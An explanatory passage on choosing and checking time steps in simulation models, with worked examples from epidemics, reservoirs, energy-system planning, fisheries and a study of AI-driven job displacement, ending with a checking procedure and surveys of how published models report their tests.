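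Split-step methods divide the model by process. Air pollution models often move the chemicals with the wind for one time step and then compute their reactions over the same length of time, so that each process can have a method that suits it. This simple splitting is first-order accurate, but taking half a step of wind, a full step of chemistry and another half step of wind makes it second order.

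Calculating two processes one after the other can hide a shortfall when both are large and nearly cancel. Suppose a bank starts the day with 10 million euros in cash, pays out 50 million in the morning and receives 50 million in the afternoon. A program that books the whole day's receipts before the payments never shows a balance below 10 million, even though the bank is 40 million short by noon.

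### Finding the moment of a switch

Some models change their equations when a variable crosses a limit and, for example, a valve opens, a fuse blows or a dam begins to erode. A method called event location finds the time of the crossing. After each step, the program checks whether the difference between the variable and the limit has changed sign. If it has, the program searches within the step for the crossing, goes back to that moment and restarts with the new equations. Circuit simulators treat switches this way.

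In the reservoir example, the dam's crest is at 120 cm. An accurate solver with 15-minute steps gives a water level of 107 cm at 3:15 p.m. and 125 cm at 3:30. A straight line between these points reaches 120 cm just before 3:26, within ten seconds of the exact time. The dam fails half an hour later, so the program can switch to a breach equation at 3:56.

A variable can cross the limit and come back within one step. Between three and six o'clock, for example, the water rises from 88 cm to 157 cm and falls to 95 cm. A solver that covers these three hours in one step finds the level below the limit at both ends and reports no event, however accurate those two values are. Checking several points inside each step helps, as does detecting when the level stops rising, since the highest value must occur then.

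### Random events in bulk

The Gillespie algorithm simulates one random event at a time, which is slow when there are millions of events. Tau-leaping instead uses a short interval, calculates the expected number of each kind of event in it, and draws the actual numbers from a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events.

In a city of a million people, with 10,000 infected and the other 990,000 susceptible, the earlier rates of 0.5 and 0.2 per day give an expected 206 infections and 83 recoveries in one hour. A one-hour leap therefore replaces about 290 separate events. The rates must hardly change during the leap. That condition holds here because even 206 extra cases raise the infection rate by only about 2 percent.

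The method can give impossible results when few people are infected. If two people are infected and the leap lasts a week, the expected number of recoveries is 2.8, and more than half of all draws give three or more recoveries, which is more than the number of people infected. Programs avoid this by shortening the leap or by simulating events one at a time again.

A hybrid simulation tracks individuals when there are few of them and uses a differential equation when there are many. This matters most at the start of an outbreak. With a reproduction number of 2.5, an epidemic that begins with one case has a 40 percent chance of dying out by luck, whereas in the differential equation it always grows. Once there are 20 cases, the chance of dying out is about one in 90 million, so the program can safely switch to the equation.

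The model also has to switch back from the equation when few people are infected. Late in an epidemic, the equation may put the number of infected people at 0.01. If the model keeps using it until enough susceptible children have been born, that fraction starts a new wave, although in reality the disease would almost certainly have disappeared.

### Short bursts of a detailed model

Sometimes nobody has a formula for the effect of the fast process, only a detailed simulation that takes a lot of computation. For example, the flow of a liquid plastic depends on how its long molecules stretch and tangle. The heterogeneous multiscale method runs a small molecular simulation for a short time, measures the resulting force, and uses it in a model of the flow. The flow model takes a long step, and then the molecular simulation is run again. The slow variables stay fixed during each molecular simulation.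 *On convergence of the projective integration method for stiff ordinary differential equations* (2013) points out that this assumes the two timescales are infinitely far apart.

Projective integration lets all the variables change. It runs the full model for a short burst, estimates how fast the variables are changing at the end of the burst, and uses those rates to extrapolate over a long gap. *Multiscale modelling of microscale heterogeneous systems* (2019) lists not having to decide which variables to freeze as an advantage of the method.

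In the polluted lake, a burst might consist of 20 explicit steps of half a day, followed by a leap of 90 days. The program then calculates 20 short steps per 100 days instead of 200. Each short step halves the excess in the water, so the burst reduces it to about a millionth of its starting size. The leap multiplies what is left by −179, but the result is still less than a thousandth of the starting excess. If the burst had only five steps, the excess would still be 1/32 of its starting size before the leap. Burst and leap together would then multiply it by −5.6, so it would grow with each cycle and the calculation would blow up.

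The reduction in computation can be large when the burst is long enough. On a small test problem, a 2020 toolbox for Matlab and Octave needed 0.6 percent as many evaluations of the equations as a standard adaptive solver, and the two results differed by two millionths.

Both methods miss whatever happens between the bursts. If the lake's critical fertiliser level falls at the start of a 90-day gap, the program can't detect the change until the next burst. Rare random events are a bigger problem because the bursts may miss them entirely. Suppose a sudden failure happens on average once in five years and the bursts cover a tenth of the time. The chance of at least one failure in ten years is 86 percent, but the chance that one falls within a burst is only 18 percent. If one does, the program may extrapolate it over the following gap as if it were a trend.

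### Replacing the event with a jump

A slow model can include a fast event without simulating how it unfolds. At each step, the program randomly determines whether the event happens, with a probability set by the hazard rate. If it does, the program draws a size for the event and changes the slow variables at once. DSICE treats the start of climate tipping this way, though the damage from tipping then builds up in stages.

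Suppose a fund grows at 6 percent a year between crashes, which occur at a hazard rate of 0.1 per year. Each crash has an 80 percent chance of taking 10 percent of the fund's value and a 20 percent chance of taking 40 percent. The average loss is 16 percent per crash, or 1.6 percent a year, so a smooth model with growth of 4.4 percent has the same expected value. In the smooth model the fund never falls, so a lender who steps in after a 30 percent loss never has to. In the model with crashes, the chance of at least one 40 percent crash in ten years is 18 percent.

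The hardest part is estimating the hazard rate and the sizes of events. The hazard rate can be estimated by counting past events, but the estimate is poor when events are rare. A record of 50 years without an event is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a hazard rate of 6 percent a year. Sizes are even harder to estimate, because a short record seldom includes the largest possible event.

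A detailed model of the fast process can be used to estimate how often an event occurs and how large it is. The modeller fixes the slow variable at several levels, runs the fast model thousands of times at each, and records both quantities. This method suits power grids and bank networks if the detailed model includes the mechanism that causes the event. Where there is neither a historical record nor a good simulation, as with many climate tipping points, modellers rely on expert judgement.

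Theory sometimes gives the hazard rate too. If small random pushes act on x in the fold equation, enough of them in the same direction can carry the lake past the unstable equilibrium before y reaches its critical level. The stable equilibrium can be pictured as the bottom of a valley and the unstable one as the top of the ridge beside it, which has height (4/3) · (−y)^(3/2). In a standard formula, the hazard rate falls exponentially with the ridge's height divided by the strength of the pushes. With a strength (variance per unit of fast time) of 0.3, moving from y = −1 to y = −0.63 halves the ridge's height and raises the hazard rate nearly 70-fold.

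A constant hazard rate would hide this rise. A jump is also instantaneous, so the model can show the damage from a bank run but cannot be used to test whether an emergency loan on the first afternoon would have stopped the run.

### A year in a few slices

Energy planners have measured the errors that such simplifications cause. They use models to choose which power plants to build over several decades, and the plants have to meet demand in each of the 8,760 hours of a year. To keep the problem small, many models divide the year into a few time slices, such as day, night and peak hours in four seasons. Others use typical days, each representing a group of similar days.

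Suppose a town always needs 100 megawatts, and its wind farm supplies 100 on half the days and nothing on the rest, for an average of 50. If planners use a model with only one average day, they will build 50 megawatts of gas plants, and the town will get half the power it needs on every calm day.

In *Short-term solar and wind variability in long-term energy system models* (2020), Ringkjøb, Haugan and colleagues planned the power and district heating of 29 European countries up to 2050, using different numbers of time slices. They compared the results with those of a model that had only 48 slices but had to meet demand under 15 scenarios of sun, wind and electricity use. They then tested the two most detailed plans under the same scenarios.

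| Slices per year | Difference in yearly cost in 2050 | Scenarios in which the plan failed to meet demand | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15–20% too low | – | 7 seconds |
| 48 | 15–20% too low | – | 70 seconds |
| 192 | 15–20% too low | – | 18 minutes |
| 672 | 2.6% | 14 of 15 | 10 hours |
| 2,016 | 0.8% | 7 of 15 | 299 hours |
| 48, with 15 scenarios | (benchmark) | 0, by design | 10 hours |

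The plan with 2,016 slices got the cost almost exactly right but still failed in nearly half the scenarios, so checking only the cost would have missed the problem. A rule that forced the 672-slice model to build reserve plants eliminated the failures but made the system 6 percent more expensive than the benchmark. The comparison is limited because the benchmark is itself a simplified model; an hour-by-hour version did not fit into the computer's memory.

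Mallapragada, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of model resolution on scenario outcomes for electricity sector system expansion*, compared plans for the Texas grid based on seasonal averages with plans based on up to 12 typical days. The averages led to as much as 35 percent more solar capacity. In an hourly model, the plans based on typical days consistently left less demand unmet. Poncelet, Delarue and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of the level of temporal and operational detail*, found that defining time slices by how much wind and sun there is can improve accuracy more than adding slices does.

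Other simplifications can distort a model more than its time resolution does. Jacobson, Mauzerall and Jenkins (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Energy System Model Resolution*, planned the American grid of 2045 with between 15 days and a full year of hourly data, and with between 3 and 26 regions. They then ran every plan hour by hour for a year. Dividing the country into only three regions could more than double the cost when carbon emissions carried a price, because the model left out bottlenecks in the power lines. Using fewer days mattered much less. But most of the short versions deliberately included the days with the least sun, the least wind and the highest demand, and the test covered a single year of weather. Jacobson and colleagues expect that more years could make time resolution matter more. Mier and Azarova (2021) found that the treatment of investment costs affected the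 results of their power market model far more than its resolution in time or space did.

### Which days to keep

Adding the most extreme days by hand does not always work, because the days that strain a grid may not look extreme in the weather data. Zhang, Sharifnia and Tindemans (2025), in *Feedback Enhancement of Time Series Aggregation for Power System Expansion Planning*, studied a test grid with Dutch wind and demand data. A few autumn and winter days accounted for most of the error in operating costs, although the typical days matched the wind and demand on those days about as well as on others. Demand was high on those days, so the grid was close to its limits and a small mismatch had a large effect on costs.

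Their method uses the grid itself to find these days:

1. Plan the grid with a small number of typical days.
2. Run the planned grid through all 365 days.
3. Find the typical day with the largest cost error and split its group of days into smaller ones.
4. Plan again, and repeat.

Running a finished plan takes much less time than finding the best one. In the larger test, finding the best plan with the whole year took almost nine hours, while running one plan through the year took six minutes.

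Zhang and colleagues also use a proof that, in a common class of models, averaging days never overestimates the operating cost. In these models, costs rise at a constant or increasing rate, and nothing carries over from one day to the next. The plan's extra cost over the cheapest possible plan is therefore no more than the gap between its estimated and actual operating costs. A planner can calculate that gap without solving the full problem.

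Storage breaks the condition because what a battery holds tonight depends on what happened yesterday. A store that lasts one day can easily cover ten calm days spread over a winter, but not ten in a row, and a set of unconnected typical days represents both cases the same way. *Robust Capacity Expansion Modelling for Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) cites a study of 35 years of German weather that found successive extreme events required significantly more storage than the worst single event. Some newer models link their typical days in calendar order for this reason.

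### Linking a planning model to an hourly one

A modeller can leave the hours out of the planning model and pass its plan to a separate hourly model. Chiodi, Deane and colleagues, in *Modelling Electricity Generation*, did this for Ireland in 2020. A planning model with 12 time slices chose the power plants, and a second model simulated them in half-hour steps. The planning model never used pumped storage, which pumps water uphill when power is cheap and releases it at peak times. The half-hourly model did, and its use almost tripled once the model included the lowest output at which large plants can run. In the plan with 40 percent renewable electricity, the expected shortage was 0.35 days a year, slightly above the Irish limit of 0.33, though the calculation counted no wind power as reliable supply.

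The difference in yearly wind output was only 0.65 percent, partly because the half-hourly model capped wind at 70 percent of supply. Local effects can be large even when the overall difference is small. Collins, Deane and Ó Gallachóir (2017), in *Adding value to EU energy policy analysis using a multi-model approach*, found that a plan for 28 countries overestimated wind and solar generation by 2.4 percent overall, while some isolated countries had to discard more than 11 percent of their wind and solar generation.

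A one-way link reveals such problems but does not change the plan. *Bidirectional coupling of a long-term integrated assessment model REMIND v3.0.0* (Gong, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) links two models in both directions. REMIND covers the world economy up to 2100 in steps of five and ten years, while DIETER calculates the German power system for every hour of one year. After each run, DIETER sends back what each kind of plant earns per unit of electricity, how much the plants run, how much wind and solar power is wasted, and the highest hourly demand that other plants must cover. REMIND then adjusts its investments, and the cycle repeats.

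In a simple version without storage, the two models' average electricity prices came within about 3 percent of each other after about ten rounds, although prices in single years could differ by 10 dollars per megawatt-hour. Each plant type's share of total generation differed by less than 5 percentage points. With storage and flexible demand, the largest differences were 6 to 7 points.

The rare hours when power is scarce caused the most trouble. Some gas plants run only in those hours and earn more than five times the average price. When DIETER passed this figure to REMIND, REMIND built far too many of these plants, scarcity vanished, and the next round built too few. A yearly average price could not convey both how valuable the plants were and how few were needed, so Gong and colleagues had to remove the extra scarcity price from the averages and add peak demand to REMIND as a separate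 requirement.

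## When is a coarse time step good enough, and how can a modeller check?

A coarse time step is good enough when the fast events it leaves out have no lasting effect on the result the modeller needs. The modeller can check part of this by running the model with shorter steps and deliberate shocks, but has to check the rest by looking for equations the model is missing.

### The case for coarse steps

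Long-run outcomes depend mostly on stocks that change slowly, such as a country's capital or the carbon in the air. If a blackout halves a country's output for a day, the country loses 0.14 percent of its output for the year. If the factories are intact, its capital a year later is practically the same. The economist Herbert Simon made this argument more generally in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Heat evens out within a room much faster than between rooms, so a forecast of tomorrow's temperatures in a building needs only the average for each room.

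isee systems, which makes the modelling program STELLA, says in its guide to time steps, *Overview*, that steps longer than one time unit are appropriate when change is slow, as in a glacier that moves over a few thousand years. Epoch AI argues that the exact timing of training runs matters little to the long-term results of its GATE model. Many fast events also reverse. Share prices recovered after the flash crash, for example, so an investor who holds shares for decades may not need a model that shows the crash.

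Fast processes are also often hard to measure. On the first day of its run in 2023, Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits at about 40 times the daily rate of Washington Mutual in 2008. A modeller working in 2022 had little basis for choosing a daily withdrawal rate, whether within or outside that range.

Output at a fine time step can also look more precise than the inputs are. Suppose an outbreak has to grow a thousandfold to fill the hospitals, and cases double every five to seven days. The hospitals will be full after 50 to 70 days, so a chart that marks a single day is misleading.

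Finally, adding detail to a model takes time. *From Clinical Benefit to Economic Value*, a review of economic studies of organ transplants, notes that short cycles make a model more complex. Chris Whitty, later England's chief medical officer, argued that a paper that is 80 percent right before a decision is worth ten that are 95 percent right afterwards, provided the authors make clear what they sacrificed for speed (quoted in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*).

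For many long-term forecasts, stocks that change slowly and limited time are convincing reasons to use a coarse step. The argument about precision supports publishing coarse results, but a modeller can still calculate in short steps and report monthly figures. Unknown parameters are the weakest reason to leave a process out. Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, a school of modelling built on stocks and feedback loops, pointed out in 1961 that omitting a variable amounts to giving it an effect of zero, which is probably wrong. Trying several values would at least show whether the unknown parameter matters.

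### One catch, two end states

Suppose a bay holds 100,000 tons of fish. The stock recovers quickly from small losses, but below 50,000 tons the fish no longer breed successfully and the stock dies out. If x is the stock in thousands of tons, t is the time in years and c is the catch per year, then

dx/dt = 2 · (100 − x) − c, while x is above 50

dx/dt = −2 · x − c, while x is below 50

Boats catch 60,000 tons in the first year, and then all fishing stops. The table gives the exact solution for four ways of spreading the same catch, each starting on 1 January.

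| Catch spread over | Stock when fishing stops | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 74,000 tons | 96,000 tons |
| 3 months | 53,000 tons | 99,000 tons |
| 1 month | 43,000 tons | 1,000 tons |
| 1 week | 41,000 tons | 1,000 tons |

The average catch for the year is the same in every row, but the stock recovers in two cases and collapses in the other two. The fish have time to grow back when the catch is spread over a year, but taking it in a month or less pushes the stock past the threshold.

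The table also shows how coarse a record can be and still give the right prediction. If the boats took the whole catch in one week, a modeller with only quarterly totals would wrongly predict a recovery. Monthly totals would be enough to predict the collapse, and weekly totals would add little. The numerical method also matters. A single explicit Euler step of one year puts the stock at 40,000 tons even when the catch is spread evenly, because no fish grow back within the step. The program then predicts a collapse that would not happen.

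### Where coarse steps fail

The fish stock combines two dangers, because the loss is irreversible and crossing a threshold determines everything that follows. A coarse step can also fail when the equations have no threshold, if losses depend on the extreme rather than the mean. One night at −4 °C can destroy an orchard's blossom even if the month averages 9 °C.

A step is also too long if someone has to make a decision within it. A model with weekly steps cannot compare closing schools on Tuesday with closing them on Friday, even though an outbreak that grows continuously at 30 percent a day would have about two and a half times as many cases by Friday.

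Speed can matter even when the change takes years. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose their jobs to AI and have to retrain. The eventual amount of automation is the same in both scenarios, but the main stage of adoption takes 14.6 years in one and 4.4 years in the other. With the faster adoption, the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force rises from 8.0 to 26.0 percent.

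The difference comes from a queue. If U is the number of people waiting or retraining and Z is the most that the system can handle per year, the number who finish per year is

M = Z · (1 − exp(−1.26 · U/Z))

In the main case, Z is 2.6 percent of the workforce. About 1.6 percent of the workforce finishes per year when 2 percent is in the queue, but only 2.6 percent finishes when 10 percent is in the queue, so each person waits much longer and more people give up. A model that included only the total number of displaced workers would give the same result for both speeds.

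### A checking procedure

A modeller can check a time step in this order:

1. List the processes in the system and how long each one takes.
2. Halve the step and compare the results.
3. Change the numerical method.
4. Print the highest and lowest values within each step.
5. Insert a short shock and see whether the output responds.
6. Ask which fast process has no equation.

### Timescales and the first choice of step

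A modeller can use the list of timescales to make a first guess at the time step. Breierova recommends a step of less than half the shortest delay in the model, while GoldSim, a maker of simulation software, advises one 3 to 10 times shorter than the timescale of the fastest process.

A time step of half the shortest delay prevents false oscillations but is not very accurate. With explicit Euler, a disturbance shrinks to 25 percent of its size over one decay time, when it should shrink to 37 percent. A step a tenth as long as the decay time gives 35 percent. Levy Yeyati uses a step of 0.025 years, or nine days, which is shorter still relative to the processes he models. Retraining without a queue takes more than nine months, and the fastest adoption he considers has a timescale of six months.

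The list should include outside disturbances as well as the model's normal processes. In *A Study of Fixed versus Adaptive Step Sizes for Phasor Dynamics Simulations* (2026), an adaptive solver's steps shrank by several orders of magnitude when a fault occurred in a power-grid simulation. A modeller can use a record of such steps to find fast periods missing from the list.

### Halving the step

Levy Yeyati repeated his calculations with a step of 0.0125 years. Across ten comparisons of adoption speeds and retraining capacities, the share of workers leaving the labour force changed by at most 0.004 percentage points. He also calculated how much productivity would have to rise for faster adoption to be worth its costs. In the main comparison, this threshold is 7.2 percent when time outside work has some value and 12.0 percent when only market output counts. Changing the step moved thresholds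 of the first kind by at most 0.032 percentage points and those of the second kind by at most 0.048.

The changes are tiny compared with the jump from 8 to 26 percent, so the step almost certainly does not cause that jump. One reason is that he solves the equation for the queue exactly within each step, holding only the rates of retraining and leaving fixed. But along with changing the step, he extended the period for counting costs from 100 to 150 years and recalibrated the model, and the effects of all these changes could partly cancel. Recalibration also forces the result for slow adoption back to 8.0 percent. It would be cleaner to halve the step with everything else fixed, and recalibrate afterwards.

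Halving a time step sometimes changes the result. *Global climate modeling of the Martian water cycle* (2026) reports that cutting one of a Mars model's steps from 15 to 7.5 minutes significantly altered the simulated water cycle. The older version had matched observations partly because its errors cancelled out. A worse match after halving is therefore no reason to return to the longer step, but it means other parts of the model need attention.

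A time step that works at a model's standard settings may fail at others, so one test at those settings is not enough. In simulations of star clusters, *ReLaTS* (2026) found that the longest adequate step depended on where the stars started. *Shortening the runtime using larger time steps* (2021) tested models of ocean life with many sets of parameters. Doubling the usual step hardly affected how well the models fitted, but with a step 64 times as long the calculation diverged for almost half of the sets. Doubling the step is a useful test because it can show that a modeller could halve the computing time with little effect on the results.

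Random models need more care. If a program adds an independent random shock of the same typical size at every step, halving the step doubles the number of shocks and raises the standard deviation of their yearly sum by 41 percent. The modeller therefore has to rescale the shocks when the step changes. *Reporting Guidelines for Simulation-based Research in Social Sciences* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2012) does this in an example about the spread of a new product. Two runs can also differ by chance. *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics* (2026) avoids this by using the same random shocks at every step length, adding up the shocks from short steps to get those for longer steps.

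### Another method and another program

Switching to another integration method can reveal errors that stay large even when the modeller halves the time step. isee systems' *Choosing the appropriate integration method and DT* notes that explicit Euler makes a steady oscillation grow at any step length. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which combines four estimates of the rate within each step, is usually far more accurate. In an example from isee systems' *integration methods and dt*, it kept the largest relative error to 0.0077 percent without a shorter step. Runge-Kutta works less well when an input jumps suddenly. With any method, extremely short steps let rounding errors build up.

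A modeller should compare the results that matter for the decision across different time steps and solvers. *Understanding the impact of numerical solvers on inference for differential equation models* (2023) found that the choice of fixed step could change both the estimated parameters and the simulations in a model of Germany's COVID-19 outbreak. In river models, however, *Reclaiming First Principles* (2026) found that different solvers gave slightly different flows but almost the same estimates of how strongly each parameter affected them.

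Switching programs can also change a model's results. Seppelt and Richter (2005), in *It was an artefact not the result*, ran a model of predators and prey in several modelling tools. The results differed even with the same numerical method, and sometimes between versions of one tool, without any warning to the user. Simulistics, which makes modelling software, could not reproduce one of the paper's results, and a corrigendum followed, but modellers still need to check whether their results depend on the program.

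### Extremes and shocks

A program can keep the highest and lowest values of a variable without saving every step. Rahmandad and Sterman's example advances in steps of about three days and saves results once a year. Two extra variables store the highest adoption rate so far and the time it occurred. In the main case, the peak comes after 3.3 years on average, so yearly readings of the rate would miss it.

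The modeller can then compare these extremes with known limits, such as the level at which a dam overflows or a lender sells. If the program receives only averages, the modeller also has to find the inputs' extremes in a finer record. In the fishing example, the highest weekly catch would show the danger that the yearly total hides.

The shock test applies a large change in a single step and compares the result with a run that spreads the same total change over a longer period. The modeller should fix the total rather than the rate, because a rate applied for one step produces half the total change when the step is half as long.

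Levy Yeyati uses such a pulse to calculate the cost of displacing one more worker. At the peak of the slower transition, the cost is 2.51 years of average earnings, of which 1.29 falls on other people in the queue. Five years later, the total is 1.22, so the model does respond to the timing of a short event. But his pulses are too small to reveal a distant threshold. In the bay, removing one extra ton from a full stock does not reveal the collapse at 50,000 tons. To find such a threshold, the modeller has to increase the shock until the outcome changes qualitatively or the shock becomes implausibly large.

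If a model reaches the same end state whether a shock is sudden or gradual, a coarse time step may be good enough. But the model may lack the process that would make the outcomes differ, and running it more times cannot show which explanation is right.

### Looking for the missing equation

A modeller can look for missing processes by going through the real system's past failures and asking which equation in the model would have produced each one. For example, a bank model with no equation for frightened depositors could not have produced a bank run. People who run the system can add unpublished near misses to the list.

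Levy Yeyati's model leaves out the further job losses that would follow if displaced workers cut their spending. It also assumes that AI adoption follows a smooth curve, which he treats as the total for the economy while acknowledging that individual firms may switch abruptly. That is reasonable if firms switch at different times, but less so if one new AI product leads many of them to switch in the same month.

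A modeller who finds a missing process can add an equation, add a random jump, or state the omission next to the result. Stating the omission may be enough if the model is for comparing slow trends, but not if someone will use it to set the size of an emergency reserve.

### Checks in published models

Standard lists of tests for system dynamics models have included a time-step test for decades. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17 tests in 1980, and John Sterman's list of 12 in 2000 added one for numerical error. *Optimal control strategies supported by system dynamics modelling*, a study of hookworm disease in China, describes a comparison of time steps and a checklist for missing variables.

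Surveys suggest that many published models are too poorly documented for readers to repeat such tests. Rahmandad and Sterman reviewed 27 simulation articles from 2010 and 2011 in the field's own journal, and 16 gave no equations. *Evolution and Reproducibility of Simulation Modeling in Epidemiology and Health Policy* (Jalali, DiGennaro and colleagues, 2021) found that almost half of 1,613 articles did not report the details of their models. In a closer examination of 100 of those articles, testing was among the criteria met least often. *Dynamic Simulation Models of Suicide and Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Gariepy, Zahan and colleagues, 2024) found that only 13 of 22 studies reported even the unit of time.

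Health economists often use models that move patients between states, such as "stable" and "after a stroke", once per time step, or cycle. Counting patients only at the start or end of a cycle shifts events by about half a cycle. Averaging the two counts, known as a half-cycle correction, largely fixes this, much as the trapezoidal method does. Of the 103 studies of blood thinners covered in *Factors influencing the cost-effectiveness of novel oral anticoagulants*, 20 used one-year cycles and only 10 reported a half-cycle correction. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Pembrolizumab for the treatment of Non–Small-Cell lung cancer*, a review of lung cancer models, most studies scarcely justified their cycle length.

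These figures count only reported tests, and some modellers may have run tests they never mentioned. Rahmandad and Sterman's guidelines require modellers to report the time step and the numerical method, but list a test of sensitivity to the step only as preferred. A stricter rule would add little to a paper, since Levy Yeyati describes his test in one sentence.

A time step that works in one model can give wrong results in another if its published description is imprecise. *Solarprop 2.0* (2026) compares a program for cosmic rays in the solar system with an earlier published model, whose time step is described as one that "varies as" a certain ratio, which leaves the constant of proportionality unspecified. Setting the step equal to the ratio greatly distorted the results, while doubling the program's own fixed step from 1,000 to 2,000 seconds did not change them.
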